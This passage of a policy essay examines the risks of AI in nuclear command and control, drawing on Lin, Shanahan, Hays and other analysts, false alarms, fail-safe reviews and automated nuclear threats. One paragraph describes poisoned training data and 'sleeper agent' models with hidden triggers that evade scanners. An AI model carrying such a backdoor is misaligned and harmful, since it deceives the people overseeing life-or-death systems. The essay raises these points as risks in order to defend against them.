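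An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine may take less. Any time officers spend reviewing an AI's warning leaves the president less time to decide, and Lin answers "no" on whether decision-making allows time for review. According to an Irregular Warfare Center analysis, Russia's hypersonic missiles and antisatellite capabilities are shortening the time available to verify an alert.

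Missile warning should therefore have its own column, with a "no" for review time. That would reduce its count from about four to about three, even before considering whether it has a close commercial equivalent. Planning needs a similar division, because staff may have to draft new options during a crisis.

Lin's other arguments support the change. His slides list missile warning among the tasks where AI would bring little benefit, because physics sets the limits. He also suggests banning antisatellite weapons, space-to-surface weapons and submarine-launched missiles that fly unusually low and fast. Such bans might give leaders more time and so reduce the pressure to use AI. The effect of an AI error also depends on a country's forces and plans, since a false warning is more dangerous where missiles may be launched on warning.

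### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control. The United States said in 2022 that a human would stay in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. France endorsed similar wording that year, and Britain promised to maintain human political control of its weapons. In November 2024, China reported that Presidents Xi and Biden had stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin cites no similar statement from Russia.

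Lin welcomes these promises but thinks they leave out what the human is supposed to do. An automated chain might begin with satellite and radar data and end with a confident recommendation to the president. The president would still decide, so a human would be in the loop, but the president would know only what the AI had provided. People also tend to defer too readily to a computer's output, which psychologists call automation bias. In his slides, Lin asks what the promise would mean if the president got all his information from screens driven by GPT.

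It is also unclear how much "the loop" covers. The American and French wording mentions informing a decision, so it could extend to assessing early warning, but it applies only to actions a government considers critical. The Xi-Biden statement concerns the decision itself. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". These have no fixed definition either, but they make governments discuss what people should be doing. He also wants people involved for their wisdom, compassion and fear of nuclear war.

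The 1979 alarm suggests a more practical requirement. Officers could overrule the computer because they had independent data, knew how to read it and had authority to act on it. Procedures can undermine this ability. In June 1980, the duty controller's instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so the result was much the same as if he had trusted the computer too much.

### Treaties and unilateral restraint

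Lin thinks countries are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits for military AI, because they could not verify compliance. In past arms control, countries could use satellites to watch silos and submarines being built and missiles being tested. AI development happens indoors, and civilian companies do most of it. On-site inspectors would need to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. If models are as opaque as Lin says, even an inspector with full access to a model's numbers might not know what it would do. According to his slides, Russia and Western countries don't even agree on what counts as AI.

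The treaties he has in mind concern what an opponent's AI might do. If one country used AI and better sensors to find another's missile submarines, it might be tempted to strike first. Few governments would give up such a capability without proof that their rivals had done the same. But a country has good reason to prevent its own false alarms whatever its rivals do, so Lin's six criteria don't depend on inspections.

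Lin still sees value in informal talks, shared concerns and commitments in principle. In 2023 the Biden administration began seeking support for a political declaration on responsible military AI, which leaves each country to decide what words like "responsible" mean. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that the Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration, but that it seems to be getting little attention.

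### Where AI could strengthen human control

AI might also help keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates people who work with the weapons, looking for signs such as financial trouble, drug misuse or security violations. This produces a lot of information, and Lin proposes that an AI flag items for human review. AI could also help check identities at entrances, for example by recognizing how a person walks.

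Using AI to screen personnel fits several of Lin's criteria, because reviewers usually have time to investigate a flag and could do the screening without the AI. It would also help against hostile insiders. But reviewers may never look at someone the AI fails to flag, so human review would catch false accusations better than missed threats. An AI mistake in controlling entry could also keep out a crew with a valid order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never rule.

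### Does AI only reorganize what is known?

Lin also claims that AI cannot create new facts, and that its results are "a reorganization or reinterpretation of what is already known". People, by contrast, he says, can sometimes intuit or speculate about what lies beyond current knowledge.

Mathematical results from 2026 make this hard to defend. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. The AI found a method whose exponent grows roughly as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is. Complexity theorist Lance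 Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Earlier in October, OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems, though its AI had solved under 10 percent of those it tried, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

Lin could reply that a proof only makes explicit what the axioms already imply. But this is equally true of human proofs, so the reply would not distinguish AI from human mathematicians.

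Lin's nuclear argument doesn't depend on the claim. The problem in 1979 was determining whether missiles were in the air, and no amount of mathematical ability can do that from data that would look the same either way. The OpenAI proof also came with a version that a computer could check line by line, but a president with a missile warning has no such check before the deadline, which is why Lin's condition about ground truth matters.

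Lin's slides make a related argument that combining more sensor data quickly becomes computationally intractable. The new algorithm doesn't help with this in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Lin's view of AI may lead him to underestimate the danger from an opponent. His slides suggest that AI will mostly refine existing warhead designs and is unlikely to produce new kinds of weapon. If AI can make real discoveries, there is less reason to be confident of that and more reason to worry about his own example of finding hidden submarines.

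## How other analysts apply the cyber precedent to AI

Analysts of AI in nuclear command rarely cite Lin's book, although many share its concerns. Of four detailed analyses from 2025 and 2026, only Hays's cites it, in a single note on the cyber and electronic weaknesses of digital equipment. Hays also cites Lin's 2025 article on AI.

Two other pairs of authors have a looser connection to Lin. Mishra and Reiner (2025) thank him for his insights in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, but they don't cite the book in any of their 35 notes. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) link to his AI article in passing, so they know of it, but it may not have shaped their argument.

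The other two detailed analyses don't cite Lin. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who founded the Pentagon's first operational AI program, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) for the Arms Control Association's journal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists. Where these two agree with Lin, they give his argument some independent support, but the field is small and its members go to many of the same meetings.

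### Is AI already in nuclear command?

Mishra and Reiner write that AI has been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. Citing Vladislav Chernavskikh of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), they say missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify launches. They also describe Pathfinder, a tool that lets NORAD combine data from more than 300 sensors. Yet Shanahan wrote in the same month that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3.

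Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of AI. Mishra and Reiner include programs that follow rules written by people, while Shanahan is mainly concerned with models that learn from data. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought the United States used rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces and was probably exploring machine learning. Lin's warnings about opaque models apply only to machine learning, so decades of experience with rule-based warning software provides little evidence about whether learned models would be safe.

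The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to adopt AI for nuclear uses. In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp saw both opportunities and risks in such uses. When they revisited the article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, except for AI in NC3 cybersecurity.

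### Which uses worry analysts most

Hays sees three main ways AI could help. It could aid warning by combining sensor data and distinguishing missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. It could aid decision-making by working like a fast war game, estimating how an adversary would respond to a particular move. It could aid communications by detecting jamming and rerouting messages faster than a person could. His evidence comes mostly from research projects and conventional programs, so it shows what engineers are attempting but not how well AI would perform in a nuclear crisis.

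Hays and the workshop both sorted uses of AI by risk. The table shows their judgments alongside how many of Lin's six safety conditions he thought each function met.

| Use of AI | Hays | Federation of American Scientists workshop | Lin's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Low risk | Low risk | 6 |
| Warning | High if opaque models drive the threat assessment | Low for rule-based data fusion | About 4 |
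| Planning and targeting | Medium | Higher risk | 5 |
| Communications | Medium for automatic rerouting | Lower, but rising with generative AI | 2 |
| Decision support | High under time pressure | Higher risk | 1 |

The sharpest disagreement is over using AI for planning, which Lin rates fairly safe because people usually have time to review a plan. Workshop participants worried that an AI would need a lot of accurate data about an adversary's forces and intentions, and that some of this data might be guesswork. Review time helps only if the reviewers have better information to check the plan against. An error they miss could stay in the president's list of options until a crisis.

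Some of the low ratings also depend on how engineers build the system. Hays puts AI training simulators in the low-risk group, but NORAD's 1979 false alarm began with simulated data reaching a live display. A more realistic simulator would make that kind of mistake harder to spot. Hays also warns that software that reroutes messages could accidentally leave out a key decision-maker.

### What carries over from cyber risk

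Complexity is the closest match. Shanahan worries about errors passing from one AI model to the next. For example, an image-recognition model might label a fuel truck as a missile launcher. A language model might then summarize that finding and leave out the uncertainty, and a planning tool could treat the summary as fact. Each model might have passed its own tests. Shanahan adds that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that no current simulation can show how the whole enterprise would behave in a crisis. He gives no real case of such a cascade, so the mechanism remains plausible rather than observed.

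Lin's concern about systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces also applies to AI. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI is central to the part of the Pentagon's joint command strategy that interprets incoming data, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. In Lin's satellite scenario, the danger comes from an attack on equipment that has both nuclear and conventional roles. But with AI, the two forces may share only information. An intelligence officer could use a language model to draft an assessment that reaches the president without any AI being connected to NC3.

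Isolation would not prevent this, although it protected the legacy system from hackers. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a rule would take little effort to introduce but would be hard to apply to an assessment that draws on dozens of earlier reports.

Officers would have no more time to check an AI's warning than to search for malware, so the problem of time pressure carries over to AI almost unchanged. Hays cites the *USS Vincennes*, an American cruiser with a highly automated combat system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He recommends that NC3 designers put resilience ahead of speed.

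Weapons officials in GAO's 2018 report were falsely confident that their systems were secure, whereas Shanahan worries that leaders will trust an AI's output too much. The design of a display could be enough to mislead them. In the workshop report, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists compares a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", though both could be based on the same data. Shanahan also warns of the opposite error, in which a leader rejects a correct output because of a gut feeling.

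### How a learned model can fail without an attacker

A learned model can fail without an intruder, even when everyone is doing their job. One common cause is distribution shift, in which conditions in use differ from those in the training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that very little data exists on nuclear crises, so a model trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals.

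VRYAN, a Soviet computer program, is a partial precedent. Moscow used it in the early 1980s to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop*, citing a 1990 US intelligence review, that its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN did not use machine learning, and it became biased without being hacked. A learned model could absorb the same bias from its training data, where it would be harder to see.

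Faults in learned models are also harder to find. Lin's remedy of running old and new systems side by side would catch frequent errors but could easily miss rare ones. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 threat conferences, a rate of about 98 a year. If a new model wrongly declared an attack in 1 of every 10,000 such events, the chance of seeing even one such error in ten years of parallel running would be about 9 percent. A 95 percent chance would take roughly 300 years.

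The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, but engineers can also reason from its code about cases that have never occurred. That is much harder with an opaque model. Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have preferred deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. A learned model can also be deterministic, but it may give the same wrong answer every time it receives a certain radar pattern, and nobody will know until that pattern appears.

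Repairs to an AI model are also less certain than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug by changing a few lines, then test the parts that depend on them. But retraining a model to correct one error can alter its behavior elsewhere, so developers may have to repeat much of the earlier testing.

Attackers can exploit these weaknesses. In data poisoning, they alter some of the training data so that the model learns something false. They may also plant a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until it receives a hidden trigger. Ordinary malware scanners would find little in either case, because the fault is in the model's numerical weights. Independent sensors would still help against a false warning, whatever its cause.

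### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written by Isabelle Williams in September 2026, calls for a new kind of fail-safe review. A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of how well a country protects its nuclear systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Williams argues that AI undermines earlier reviews' assumptions that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions and that engineers can test a technology adequately.

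Lin's book shows that the first and third assumptions were already doubtful for complicated conventional software, and AI makes them weaker. Williams wants the reviews to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as command systems, which fits Shanahan's point about indirect influence. A review could at least establish where a military uses AI, without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

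Another article in War on the Rocks recommends a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, modeled on civil nuclear safety rules. Unlike a promise to keep a human in the loop, this would force governments to say how much risk they accept. Someone would still have to show that a system met the limit. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no comparable figures exist for a learned model in a nuclear crisis. A limit might work better as a reason to reject systems whose risk nobody can estimate.

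The idea of fail-safe reviews has reached diplomacy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing*, former senior American officials discussed the risk of accidental or unauthorized nuclear use with Chinese counterparts in 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either alone. Lin is less hopeful about AI treaties, but modest steps such as exchanging review methods would avoid the verification problem that worries him.

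### AI as a means of attacking NC3

A country that keeps AI out of its nuclear systems could still face attackers who use it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected AI to make hacking more efficient. Williams cites a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic found governments and other groups trying to use advanced AI for cyber operations. Neither source describes an AI-assisted intrusion into a nuclear system.

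AI may make it much easier to find flaws in software, but attackers still need a way in, and an isolated circuit gives them few. Isolation can fail, as when Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. Still, designers should worry most about AI where the modernized system uses internet-style networks and commercial software. Attackers can study copies of commercial products for as long as they like before trying to enter a military network.

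Defenders can use the same tools. Schwartz and Horowitz list searching for weaknesses in a country's own NC3 as one of the benefits of AI, and the work that Scharre and Depp mention suggests that the Pentagon is already using AI to help defend the system. Defenders have the advantage of seeing their own code and designs, but they also have to fix the weaknesses they find, which could be slow for equipment that must work at all times.

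Some attacks need no access to NC3. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate a video of a political or military leader during a crisis, or use language models to produce disinformation aimed at particular officials. This is Lin's social media scenario, except that AI makes the false material cheaper to produce and more convincing.

War games give some evidence of what leaders might do with a successful intrusion. In experiments by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, many players who could exploit a flaw in an opponent's NC3 chose to do so. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Those percentages alone don't show that the exploit caused the attacks, because that would take a comparison with groups that lacked one. If AI gives more countries this kind of access, more leaders will have to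 decide whether to use it.

### Could AI improve warning or buy time?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. It can process far more data than a human team in the same time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that an American president may have less than 20 minutes to decide on retaliation, so faster and more accurate detection could help prevent close calls. The Center also gives the main objection, the lack of data from real nuclear conflicts.

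In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a malfunction because a real attack would probably have involved more missiles and because ground radars had not detected any. In their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp treat his judgment as an example of the contextual understanding that AI often lacks. But a programmer could have written both of Petrov's checks into ordinary software. The harder problem is thinking of the right checks in advance, which Petrov did not have to do.

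Fewer false alarms would not necessarily mean less danger. Suppose an old system produces 100 false alarms and officers miss 1 percent of them, so one gets through. A better system produces only 10, but officers have come to trust it and miss 20 percent, so two get through. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why testing the AI alone is not enough. Testers also need to measure how well officers catch its mistakes, including after it has been right for years.

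Whether AI would give leaders more time to decide is also uncertain. Workshop participants thought faster analysis might do so, but might also encourage leaders to act sooner and speed up the conflict. They recommended comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, such as changes in nuclear doctrine. Giving up launch on warning, for instance, would gain more time than any improvement in data processing, though it would weaken deterrence somewhat.

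### Automation as a nuclear threat

Lin treats automation mainly as a source of mistakes, while Schwartz and Horowitz consider a government that might want it because it is dangerous. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to change their mind, which makes the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

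The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to act. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system because new weapons leave less time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also support aggression.

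Three survey experiments in Britain used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In the first, 800 members of the public read a vague warning. Half then read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

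*Delegating Destruction*, published by Schwartz and Horowitz in January 2026, reports three experiments on automated nuclear threats. In the first, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher when a computer was in charge than when Putin kept control. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20 percent compared with 10.9 percent). The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision, and the third used that milder wording with 117 members of Parliament. All three found some advantage for automated threats, although Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence somewhat inconsistent.

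The experiments show that the idea could tempt a leader, but they leave out much of what would make it difficult. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government might suspect that Putin had kept a way to stop it, and could not easily check. The threat would also be somewhat weaker if NATO feared a launch by mistake, because backing down offers less safety when faulty sensors or a hacker could set off the weapons anyway. Members of the public expected more accidents with automation, but members of Parliament did not.

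AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* offers a more general reply, arguing that laws, a lack of training data and the political nature of nuclear decisions will keep AI out of launch control. But an American law and an understanding between the United States and China do not bind Russia. A crude launch rule would need no data from past nuclear wars, and switching on a system that used one would be a political decision.
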